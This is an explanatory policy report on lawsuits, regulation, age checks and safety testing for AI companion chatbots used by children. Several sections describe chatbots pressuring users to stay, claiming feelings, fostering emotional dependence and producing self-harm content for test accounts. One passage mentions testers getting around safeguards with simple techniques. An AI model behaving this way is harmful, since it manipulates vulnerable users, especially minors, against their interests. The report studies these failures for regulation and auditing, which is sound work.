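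After similar suits against Meta, the company agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, but only eight states are suing OpenAI, so they have much less bargaining power unless others join them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

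The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, approve characters, enforce age limits, use personal data and make money from engagement.

The FTC used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The study cannot end in a fine, but the agency can use what it learns to bring cases later. The findings could also be valuable because outside researchers rarely see companies' usage records or test results. But such studies are slow. The FTC demanded information from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

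### Italy's action against Replika

Well before the American lawsuits, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power under the GDPR against the companion app Replika. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block those who said they were minors. The Garante found that Replika could give children replies unsuitable for their age. It also found that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing children's data, because minors cannot validly enter into such a contract under Italian law.

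The Garante suspended the order in June 2023 on conditions that included better protection for minors. It continued its investigation and in April 2025 fined Luka €5 million. The decision rested on three main findings:

- Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for using people's data when the Garante first intervened.
- Its privacy notice was inadequate.
- It had no age checks at that time, although it said that it excluded minors.

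The Garante found that Replika's newer age checks were still deficient and ordered Luka to correct them. It opened a separate investigation into how the company trains its model. Luka could challenge the fine in an Italian court.

As a privacy regulator, the Garante could act quickly because it did not have to prove that any child had become dependent or come to harm. But the GDPR governs only the use of data, so a version of Replika with a clear privacy notice and reliable age checks could still send adult users messages begging them to stay.

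### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws and court judgments that penalise speech. If it fully protects chatbot replies, it will be much harder for families to sue over them and harder for states to regulate them.

Character.AI tried to end Garcia's case on First Amendment grounds. It pointed out that courts had repeatedly dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and argued that its users have a right to receive what the characters write (AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*). Garcia replied that speech requires an intention to convey a message, which a language model does not have, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported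 her. It pointed to copyright law, which does not protect text that no human created, and argued that a court needed more facts before deciding.

Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it (WUFT, 2025). Her wording left the company free to raise the issue again with more evidence. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from a free speech organisation, criticised her analysis as cursory and warned against placing AI output entirely outside the First Amendment, which she had not done. The case settled before she could decide whether the output was speech.

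The argument from intention is not very convincing. The provider has intentions too, since it writes the character's instructions. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot about contraception also has the same interest in the answer whether or not the software meant it. And a government that could freely censor chatbots could control much of what people now read. Courts will therefore probably give chatbot output some protection. Companies could still be liable for what their chatbots say, just as they can be liable for fraud even though they commit it with words.

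The states' suits partly avoid the question of whether ChatGPT's replies are speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, so a state can challenge what OpenAI told parents about ChatGPT without settling that question. It will return in other cases, such as a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University, where a widow is contesting OpenAI's free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

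### What this means for the state laws

A law that restricts speech because of its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Minors have free speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the evidence of harm was weak.

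New York's rules on what chatbots may write are the most exposed to legal challenge. The state could defend its ban on encouraging self-harm fairly easily, but it would struggle to show a compelling need to stop a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old which poem it prefers. Vague wording is another weakness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California's duty to take reasonable measures is milder, but many of the state's rules still depend on what a reply says.

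CHILD USA is more optimistic about narrow rules for minors. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites. The case is good support for keeping sexual role-play from children, because states have long been able to restrict minors' access to sexual material. It is much weaker support for a ban on flattery, since states have no similar power to restrict that.

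Courts have had little chance to rule on these two chatbot laws because their main duties have not yet taken effect. Challenges to two other California laws suggest how courts may rule. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a requirement in one of them for companies to assess and reduce the risk of children seeking or seeing harmful content online, because it made companies give opinions on speech. A chatbot provider could make the same argument against SB 1119's risk assessments.

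In 2025 the same court left most of a law on addictive social media feeds in force, but blocked a rule that hid the number of "likes" from children by default. Limits on a chatbot's memory, notifications and session length are more likely to survive a legal challenge than rules on its output, because they apply whatever the chatbot writes. But the decision on likes shows that a court can still block a rule even if it is called a design rule.

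### What companies changed

Several companies changed their products after legal action, sometimes on the same day.

| Date | Company | Preceding action | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Luka | The Garante's emergency order | Added age checks to Replika |
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Garcia's suit, filed the same day | Announced suicide prevention resources |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A suit by two Texas families | Announced a more restricted model for teenagers |
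| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI | The Raines' suit, filed the same day | Published plans for better blocking and easier access to emergency services |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | The Raines' suit and the FTC inquiry | Introduced parental controls |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI | Suits by several families and the FTC inquiry | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Dozens of private suits and Florida's | Introduced ChatGPT for Teens |

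The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused these changes. Safety features that companies announced on the day of a suit must already have been in development, and lawmakers and journalists were also putting pressure on the companies. The link is clearest for Replika, because the Garante made better protection for minors a condition of lifting its order.

Some of the changes also require much more of a company than others. OpenAI's parental controls of September 2025 block romantic role-play and filter sensitive content, but only after a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. The teenager can undo the link, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. CHILD USA asks whether such controls reduce harm or only create "the appearance of diligence". Character.AI went much further when it ended open-ended chats for minors, which California's first chatbot law, signed a month earlier,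 did not require. A company facing several wrongful death suits may decide that its teenage customers are no longer worth the risk, even if no court has ruled against it.

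## How can a provider know who is a child, and what do age checks cost?

A provider can ask users how old they are, estimate their age from their behaviour or face, check an official document, or accept a signal from a phone or a separate app. These methods are collectively called age assurance. Users usually have to reveal more about themselves when the method is more reliable, and every method mistakes some children for adults and some adults for children.

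### How each method works

With self-declaration, the user types a birth date or ticks a box. This reveals very little about the user and excludes nobody, but a child can get past the check by typing a different year, as BEUC's testers did on Character.AI and My AI.

A provider can use a person's behaviour to estimate whether they are a minor, without asking them for anything. It trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, and the model learns which patterns are typical of minors. The model then estimates the probability that each other account belongs to a minor, and the provider treats accounts above a chosen threshold as children's. Mistakes are likely at first because a new account offers little evidence. The provider must also analyse everyone's behaviour, including that of the children the method is supposed to protect.

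Facial age estimation uses a selfie or a short video. The software checks that it shows a live person and not a photograph, measures the face, and compares the result with many faces of known age. It then estimates the user's age without needing to identify them. Australia's government-commissioned Age Assurance Technology Trial reported in 2025 that the method was 92% accurate for people aged 18 or over, but less accurate for those within two or three years of 16. It is therefore least accurate for teenagers, the group for whom legal age limits matter most. A 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

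Providers can allow for these errors with a buffer. If the limit is 18, the software might accept only people who look at least 21 and send everyone else to another check. This stops most 16-year-olds, but many 19-year-olds will then have to show a passport.

In a document check, the user photographs an identity card or passport, and the software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. It usually also compares the document's photo with a selfie, so that a child cannot use her mother's card. The birth date is far more reliable than an age estimate, but the provider or its contractor handles the user's name, face and document number.

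With an app-store signal, apps get the user's age bracket from the phone. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app must request a signal giving one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over (Eichen and Leong). A parent can enter the correct age just once to cover all the apps on a child's phone. But the Act doesn't require anyone to verify that age, so a teenager who sets up her own phone can still lie.

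The EU's age-verification app, which the European Commission announced on 15 April 2026, can confirm to a website that a user is over 18 without sharing the user's identity document, name or birth date. Liebermann explains in *European Commission announces digital age verification app* that users prove their age with an official document such as a passport or national identity card. According to Euronews (2026), the user downloads the app, gives consent, scans the document and its chip, and completes a face check. The app then stores a digital proof of age.

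In the Commission's technical design, each proof of age is meant to be used only once, so two websites cannot compare proofs to identify a shared visitor. The body that issues the proofs should also not learn where the user presents them. This protects privacy much better than uploading a passport to a companion app, but it does not stop a child from borrowing an adult's unlocked phone.

### How the large providers sort their users

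OpenAI first estimates a ChatGPT user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed and what times of day the user is active. It moves users it estimates to be minors to an under-18 version with more content filters, and has said that it also uses this version when it is unsure. An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake with a selfie, though the accuracy of face scans depends partly on image quality (ITIF).

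Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves. Character.AI no longer lets under-18s hold open-ended chats. An adult mistaken for a minor therefore loses much more on Character.AI than on ChatGPT, where she can still ask most of her usual questions while she gets the mistake corrected.

### What the error rates mean for 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. Its age prediction correctly identifies 90% of the minors and misclassifies 5% of the adults. One million minors then get the adult version, and 4.5 million adults get the minors' version. Even though only 5% of adults are misclassified, they make up a third of the people in the minors' version, because the service has nine times as many adults as minors.

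The provider can change these numbers by adjusting how much evidence it requires before treating someone as a minor. If it requires more, it will bother fewer adults but miss more children. The rates below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Evidence needed to treat a user as a minor | Minors caught | Adults misjudged | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
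| Strong | 75% | 1% | 2.5 million | 0.9 million |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million |
| Weak | 97% | 15% | 0.3 million | 13.5 million |

If a provider restricts users on moderate rather than strong evidence that they are minors, it protects another 1.5 million minors and restricts another 3.6 million adults, or about 2.4 adults for each additional minor. Accepting weak evidence protects only 700,000 more minors and restricts 9 million more adults, or about 13 adults for each additional minor. The ratio rises because the minors who are hardest to identify behave most like adults.

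The two mistakes also differ in how easily the provider can correct them. An adult in the minors' version will often notice and appeal, but a 14-year-old in the adult version has no reason to report it. This is a good argument for placing users in the minors' version on moderate or even weak evidence that they are minors, provided the appeal is easy. But an appeal usually requires a selfie or a document, so millions of adults may have to choose between submitting one and using a restricted chatbot. Some minors will also appeal, and a few will look old enough to succeed.

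### What the laws require

California, New York and the proposed EU KIDS Act have similar defaults, which give the protections for minors to a user whose age the provider has not established. Eichen and Leong note that many other American state laws protect a minor only once the provider knows, or has reason to know, the minor's age. The California, New York and EU rules differ mainly in what evidence of age they accept and what happens to the data.

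In California, the phone's age signal will usually be enough for an app. If someone opens the chatbot in a browser, or the signal doesn't establish their age, the provider must have "reasonably determined" that they are not a minor. The attorney general's draft regulations would allow facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic proofs like those in the EU app, but not self-declaration. California would therefore accept an unverified age typed into a phone but reject one typed into a website, which makes sense only if a parent set up the phone.

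The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which lists the twelve unsafe features, also sets the state's rules for age checks. Until the attorney general's rules take effect, a provider must offer more than one method of checking age, and may accept a user's word about her age only if she says she is a minor. The methods must also reasonably guard against circumvention.

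New York's bill requires at least one age-check method either to avoid government identification or to let the user remain anonymous to the provider. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports a stricter rule, that one method must not rely on a government document. Under the bill's wording, a provider could offer only a passport upload and an anonymous proof based on a passport, and someone without a passport could use neither.

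The act forbids providers to use age-check data for anything else and requires them to delete it immediately after each attempt to check age, unless another law requires them to keep it. This works well for selfies and documents, but less well when a provider infers age from a user's messages and login times, because it already holds that data for other reasons and could argue that it did not collect it to check age.

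New York is also more lenient about mistakes over a user's age than about a chatbot's output. A "covered minor" is someone the provider actually knows to be under 18. A provider that used a permitted method and honestly mistook a 15-year-old for an adult would probably not break the law, but a single flattering reply to a known minor could cost it $25,000.

The EU KIDS Act is much stricter about accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms than about chatbots. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that those services would have six months to establish whether existing account holders are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose owner's age remained unknown. They could skip the check if they were highly certain that the owner was old enough, for example because of the account's creation date or a stored credit card. An adult who refused every check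 could therefore lose a social media account but still use the version of ChatGPT for minors.

Providers may also need to know more than whether a user has turned 18. California treats 16- and 17-year-olds differently on memory and lets parents block access for children under 16, so its four age brackets are useful. The age signal in the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would show only whether a user is at least 18. It would reveal less about each child, but a provider could not use it to give a 17-year-old more freedom than a 9-year-old.

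### Privacy and anonymity

The most common objection is that identifying children requires checking adults too. Schmon raises it against the EU KIDS Act. *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (Mullin, 2026) makes a similar case against the American KIDS Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in June 2026.

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that handled appeals about age. A leak from a companion app could be worse if it connected a name to months of conversations about sex, illness or a failing marriage. Even without a leak, some adults will not ask a chatbot about such things if they think the provider can identify them.

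Supporters of age checks reply that the law can require private methods. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes New York's approach as privacy-protective age determination, and the EU app shows how a service could learn that someone is an adult without learning her name. Many users have also already given their provider an email address or credit card, so an anonymous proof would add little to what it knows about them. This reply is persuasive where the law requires such a method. New York's law doesn't, because it lets a provider offer facial estimation as the alternative to a document, even if the user has to show her face.

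On 14 August 2026, France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s, partly because the ban required age checks and parliament had not included the legal safeguards needed to protect private life (Inside Privacy). Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification* similarly criticises the European Commission's April 2026 recommendation on a common age-verification framework for giving little detail on data protection law and technical parameters.

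### People without documents, and young people's access

ITIF observes that not every adult has a government document. Some who have one lack a phone that can read its chip. Facial estimation helps these people, but a 20-year-old who looks 16 may fail it repeatedly. She is then left with the minors' version, and how much she loses depends on what the provider has removed from it. In New York she would get a chatbot that is not allowed to state an opinion or remember her health problems. Similarly, where the law gives older teenagers more freedom, many 16-year-olds have no document to prove that they are not 15.

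Age checks can also cut young people off from information they have a right to seek. The French Constitutional Council also found the social media ban a disproportionate restriction on freedom of expression. For chatbots, the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that students from poorer families, who use AI tools in place of a private tutor, would suffer most if companies withdrew those tools. The warning is plausible, though it comes from an employers' group and concerns an earlier version of the bill.

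An age check need not lead to exclusion. A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT recognises as a minor can still ask about chemistry or contraception if the minors' version answers such questions properly. The risk of exclusion is greater under a law like California's, which rewards companies for excluding minors, because an accurate age check makes it easier to shut teenagers out.

### Safe defaults for everyone

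ITIF proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on when they set up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and everyone without one would count as an adult. Adults would not have to prove their age, but children whose parents never switched the flag on would not be protected.

A provider could instead make its product safe enough that it rarely needs to know who is a child. In July 2026, an expert panel advising the European Commission recommended that services be safe by design, alongside restrictions on social media for under-13s (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*). A chatbot provider could follow this advice by giving every user the minors' version and letting adults change the settings. But it would still need to check ages to stop children from changing the settings themselves.

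Some protections don't require a provider to know a user's age. China's rule that a companion must stop when the user asks to leave applies to everyone, and few adults would want a companion that begs them to stay. Bans on encouraging self-harm or hiding advertisements in replies could cover everyone for the same reason. A legislature could apply these rules to all users and require age checks only for features that adults have good reason to want, such as romantic role-play or long-term memory, much as Australia's current codes do for explicit material. Adults who only wanted help with a task such as a tax form would then not have to scan their face or show a passport.

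## Can a rule against emotional dependence be applied and tested?

An inspector can easily check whether a chatbot tells a child that it missed her, but no existing test can show whether the chatbot will make her dependent on it within six months. This matters because legislators have written the rule in two ways. An effects rule, such as the one in the proposed EU KIDS Act, forbids designs "likely to create emotional dependencies". A feature list, such as New York's, forbids particular features regardless of their effect.

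### What each kind of rule covers

Rules based on a chatbot's effects set different thresholds. The KIDS Act would require only that dependence is likely. China's Article 8 applies only if the user's real relationships are also damaged, and Australia's amendment only if the dependence is "in place of human relationships". The EU AI Act sets the threshold at significant harm. None of these provisions ties dependence to a diagnosis, a questionnaire score or a number of hours.

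An effects rule covers techniques nobody has thought of yet, and combinations of features that are harmless separately. Its disadvantage is the evidence it requires, because a provider must predict the effect on children before release, and an authority that disagrees must show why the prediction was wrong. A provider could evade the rule by testing its companion for a single afternoon, keeping no records of how young users behave over time, or blaming a child's dependence on her troubles at school.

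If a law lists forbidden features, nobody has to prove that they affect users. The provider must show that it removed the feature or, in California, that it took reasonable measures. But the provider can often replace a forbidden message with another that also keeps the user talking. Instead of "I missed you", a character could write "We stopped at the mouth of the cave. Want to know who was inside?" This message appeals to curiosity without claiming feelings or a relationship. Curiosity is also what made the most effective reply in the farewell experiments work.

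Lists can also include features that may be harmless. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a U.S. Senate bill, names frequent notifications, unprompted replies and typing bubbles, the moving dots that make software look like a person composing a message. There is little evidence that the dots make anyone dependent. ARI's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* proposes a broader default for minors, under which the chatbot would identify itself as non-human, write in an informational tone, and not promise loyalty or simulate a personality. Only a verified guardian could change this default.

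A term for a chatbot feature can be as vague as "dependence". British plans, for example, refer to "intimate functionality", which Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* describes as a category nobody has yet defined.

### Six weeks with a companion

Roeingh's example of a companion that remembers a lonely child shows how the two techniques differ. Suppose the provider knows the child's age and the conversations go as follows.

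| When | What happens | A list like New York's | The KIDS Act's effects rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, Monday | She writes that nobody sat with her at lunch, and the companion comforts her | Allowed | Allowed |
| Week 1, Tuesday | It asks whether lunch was any better | Breach, for using personal information from an earlier session | Not enough on its own |
| Week 2 | After two days without her, it writes that it missed her | Breach, for claiming a feeling | Evidence of a simulated relationship |
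| Week 3 | It promises always to be there and invites her back whenever her friends don't understand her | Breach, for implying a relationship | Stronger evidence, because it offers itself in place of her friends |
| Week 6 | She talks to it for an hour every evening and has left her drama club | Irrelevant | Evidence of dependence, though she may have had other reasons to leave |

The feature list's great strength is that it produces the same result for a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, and does so on the second day. But Tuesday's question would be a breach even if the companion then suggested a classmate the child could sit with. And if the provider replaced the later messages with cliffhangers from an adventure story, the child might be just as dependent in week 6 without any further breach.

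Under the effects rule, the strength of a case depends partly on the child's age. A 10-year-old may believe that the character waits for her, and she has little experience of friendship to compare it with. An authority could argue fairly convincingly that these messages are likely to make children her age dependent. A 17-year-old is more likely to treat the character as fiction, and the provider could say that she returns because she enjoys it, so the authority would probably need usage records to prove its case. The authority still should not assume that older teenagers are safe, since they often have more privacy and fewer limits on late-night use.

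The word "likely" is also ambiguous. Suppose 2% of the children who use a companion become dependent on it. Any one child probably won't, so the design is lawful if "likely" applies to each child separately. But if a million children use it, the provider can expect 20,000 of them to become dependent, which would make the design unlawful if "likely" applies to the whole group. A workable test would compare the companion with a version that lacks the suspect feature, to see whether the feature appreciably raises the risk for children of a given age.

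### How researchers measure dependence in people

Researchers measure dependence on chatbots mainly with questionnaires. Fang and colleagues took the "craving" questions from the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists developed for relationships between people, and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. They also used the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), from OpenAI and MIT, uses the same two scales. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) tried several scales with young adults, and *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) tested a translation of a scale called LLM-D12.

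| Scale | Typical content | How well it fits the legal idea of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Affective Dependence Scale, adapted | "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | Fairly well, because it asks about need and distress at separation |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Excessive or compulsive use that impairs other parts of life | Well for harm, less well for emotional reliance |
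| AI Dependence Scale | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | Fairly well, but the chatbot may be only a work tool |
| LLM-D12, relationship questions | "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" | Loosely, because a comforted child may not be dependent |

To validate a scale, researchers must show that its questions measure the same thing, that the score predicts something outside the questionnaire, such as failed attempts to stop, and that a given score means the same thing in different groups. The Spanish study provides evidence on the first requirement. Four of its relationship questions had scalability coefficients between 0.54 and 0.64, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.5 strong. These results do not show that people with high scores have been harmed.

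There is much less evidence for minors. Researchers have given dependence questionnaires to adolescents, but none of these four scales has an established score above which a child counts as dependent. A 10-year-old may also understand the questions differently from an adult, or not know how much time she spends on an app. Researchers surveying younger children would probably have to ask parents as well, but many parents do not know their child uses a chatbot.

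Some apparent measures of attachment correspond even less closely to the legal test. Kim and colleagues measured emotional closeness with a single question after children had read a transcript, so they captured a first impression. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* reported emotional effects, although very few used chatbots for companionship. A provider could therefore remove every companion-like feature and still have users who are anxious without its product.

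A provider can also study behaviour directly. OpenAI built classifiers to find emotional cues in real ChatGPT conversations. With similar tools, a companion provider could check whether young users try to leave and fail, or mention friends less often. This would be better evidence of change than a single questionnaire, but the provider would have to analyse children's most private messages.

### Researchers posing as children

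The simplest way to test a chatbot is to open an account while posing as a child. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate created ChatGPT accounts for fictional 13-year-olds. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) reports that the testers could get the chatbot to explain self-harm within two minutes and to write a suicide plan and note after 65 minutes. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since then, so the result is weak evidence about the current product.

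However, later tests also found serious failures. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI announced its teen version on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but the institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s and reported that some safeguards had worsened. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports failures in five key areas.

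The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. OpenAI objected that account links take several hours to become active, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* (송, 2026). If so, the test may have missed alerts that accounts linked earlier would have sent. The delay would still leave a dangerous gap on the first evening, when a worried parent might be relying on the feature most.

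In November 2026 another report found that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when the testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) attributes the report to the Center for Countering Digital Harm, which says it also ran the 2025 test. These percentages depend on which questions the testers chose, so they do not measure how often ordinary conversations with children go wrong.

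These tests mostly concern crises. BEUC's came closer to examining dependence because its testers kept talking to the same product for six weeks, in sessions of about 30 minutes. They played three vulnerable users, one each on Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. Replika often refused sensitive topics, but it gave daily rewards for returning and points for every message, with more for longer and bolder ones. A test of its replies alone would have missed these rewards. Each fictional user tried only one product and had no fixed script, so the results can't be used to rank the three products. BEUC also warns that the same message can produce a different answer next time.

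### Simulated children and benchmarks

Researchers can test chatbots by having software play the child in thousands of conversations. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test of teenagers' mental health conversations. Twelve clinicians helped write 106 situations and 22 safety criteria, and the researchers created 983 variants in which the teenager reveals more or less, accepts or refuses help, or argues with the chatbot. One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played a teenager aged 13 to 17 for up to 20 exchanges, and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the replies. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, half of them with an added instruction that the user was a teenager and that the chatbot should avoid emotional dependence.

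| Result | No added instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Failures across all criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Failures on emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Criterion on emotional dependence only partly met | 42% | 67% |
| Lowest overall failure rate | GPT-6.1 Sol, 14.0% | Muse Spark 1.3, 7.5% |
| Highest overall failure rate | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.4% | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 43.6% |

The fall from 54% to 15% is impressive for a few sentences of instructions, and it suggests that providers can remove much of the worst behaviour with little effort. But even with the instructions, the chatbots fully met the criterion on dependence in only about 18% of cases. The instructions also did not reduce failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, which stayed at 52%. The scoring was somewhat strict, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a situation if it failed in any variant of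 that situation.

The variants show why a test needs a child who turns down outside help, as a lonely child is likely to do. Without the instruction, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager turned down help, and they rose in 17 of the 18 chatbots. With the instruction, they rose by only 1.6 points.

Some of these models already have successors. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November 2026, and the test included both Gemini 3.6 Flash and the newer 3.8 version. A newer model is not necessarily safer, so a regulator would have to repeat the test after each major change.

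Other benchmarks look more directly at companion-like behaviour. *INTIMA* (2025) classifies replies that agree too readily, claim human qualities, present the chatbot as better than people or try to prolong the conversation, as well as replies that set limits. In all four model families it tested (Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4), replies that encouraged companionship were more common than replies that set limits, though these models are now well over a year old. INTIMA's categories would make a reasonable first draft of a feature list.

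In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues combined 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. Their ranking changed with the user's age and the weight given to each measure. A single safety score for all minors could therefore mislead parents, since the best model for a 17-year-old may not be the best for a 10-year-old.

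Fewer tests imitate younger children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) simulated a child aged 7 to 11, but for only five exchanges. Human reviewers judged 70% of a sample of the simulated questions clearly childlike and another 26% nearly so. *CAREBench* (2026) tests how models respond to vulnerable children and to adults who want to harm them. It uses a panel of AI judges and found gaps in every leading model.

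### Could such a test support an audit or a fine?

These tests are already useful for audits. An auditor could require a provider to run a few thousand simulated conversations before each release, explain the failures and repeat the test after correcting them. The auditor would need to keep some scenarios secret, as Mock and colleagues did, or providers could tune their chatbots to pass. The auditor should also judge the replies, not just whether the system spots danger. When chatbots mentioned a risk in their saved reasoning but did not plan all the necessary steps, 58% of the replies still failed, compared with 66% when they missed the risk in their reasoning.

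A fine for a forbidden feature is also realistic. In the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues, agreement between the two people who classified the replies ranged from 0.91 to 1 across the apps, where 1 is perfect. Character.AI's rate of 26.5% has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, so the company could not plausibly attribute the pattern to chance. An authority that repeated this test with a child's account and saved every conversation would have a strong case under a rule against pressuring children to stay.

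The larger simulations would be weaker evidence in court. In SAFE-Teen, agreement between the AI judge and most clinicians was only 0.66 on the 58 ratings where a criterion clearly applied, below the 0.8 that is commonly used as a threshold for firm conclusions. Human experts would have to confirm any failures used to justify a fine. SAFE-Teen also tested models through developers' interfaces, not the apps that children use. A provider could reply that its app has better instructions, and the effect of the teen-aware instruction shows how much that could matter. An authority would therefore have to test the app itself and record its version and settings.

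None of these tests could support a fine for causing dependence without further evidence. A test of twenty exchanges cannot reproduce six weeks of use, and simulated children do not become dependent. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of 13 models, warns that its scores do not show that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised. To prove likely dependence, an authority would have to combine tests of the product's behaviour with research on people and the provider's usage records. One randomised trial of 3,532 people, which Goutbeek cites, found that relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. That finding would help link the behaviour to its effect, although emotional attachment is not the same as dependence.

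Authorities and researchers may soon get better records from at least one provider. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Four months after the designation, OpenAI must submit to annual independent audits and give approved researchers access to internal data (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). OpenAI chooses its own auditors, which weakens the audits. Most specialised companion apps are too small for these duties to apply.

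Goutbeek proposes independent assessments modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. This would suit companion apps well, because parents could compare products and assessors could repeat each test on new versions. However, researchers know fairly well how the forces measured on a crash-test dummy injure people, but they have yet to establish how a chatbot's behaviour leads to dependence.

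### Is the standard too vague?

A serious objection to an effects rule is that providers should be able to tell whether a product is lawful before they face a fine. If they can't tell where comfort ends and dependence begins, they may remove helpful features or exclude children altogether, and small companies without lawyers will be the most cautious. Asking parents or experts does not settle where that line is. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), both groups reviewed real conversations and worried about romantic or grooming-like language, but parents also objected to companions that contradicted their family's beliefs about sexuality or politics.

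Some supporters of regulation also dislike open standards. In *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, Goutbeek argues for "prohibitions over principles", because abstract principles strain enforcement and harmful practices spread faster than courts can act. Yet his later paper proposes a duty of care for AI in emotionally sensitive situations, which is itself an open standard.

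The best reply is that companies already comply with many broadly worded standards. EU product safety law requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, without listing every way a product can hurt someone. Consumer law forbids practices likely to distort an average consumer's decisions. Legislators use broad wording because any complete list would soon be out of date. Official guidance and court decisions gradually make the wording more precise.

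But a laboratory can test whether part of a toy could choke a toddler by seeing whether it fits inside a small cylinder of fixed size. No comparable test exists for emotional dependence. Until one does, an effects rule will be much less predictable for an AI companion than the general safety rule is for a toy.

Legislators can reduce the problem by combining the two techniques. Galissaire points out that Article 9 of the KIDS Act does this for social media by adding named examples, such as autoplay, to its general ban. Article 14, on chatbots, has no comparable list of features that create dependence. According to Whitford (2026), a bill by two Democrats in the US House would require chatbot developers both to disable harmful features for minors and to assess the risk of emotional dependence regularly.

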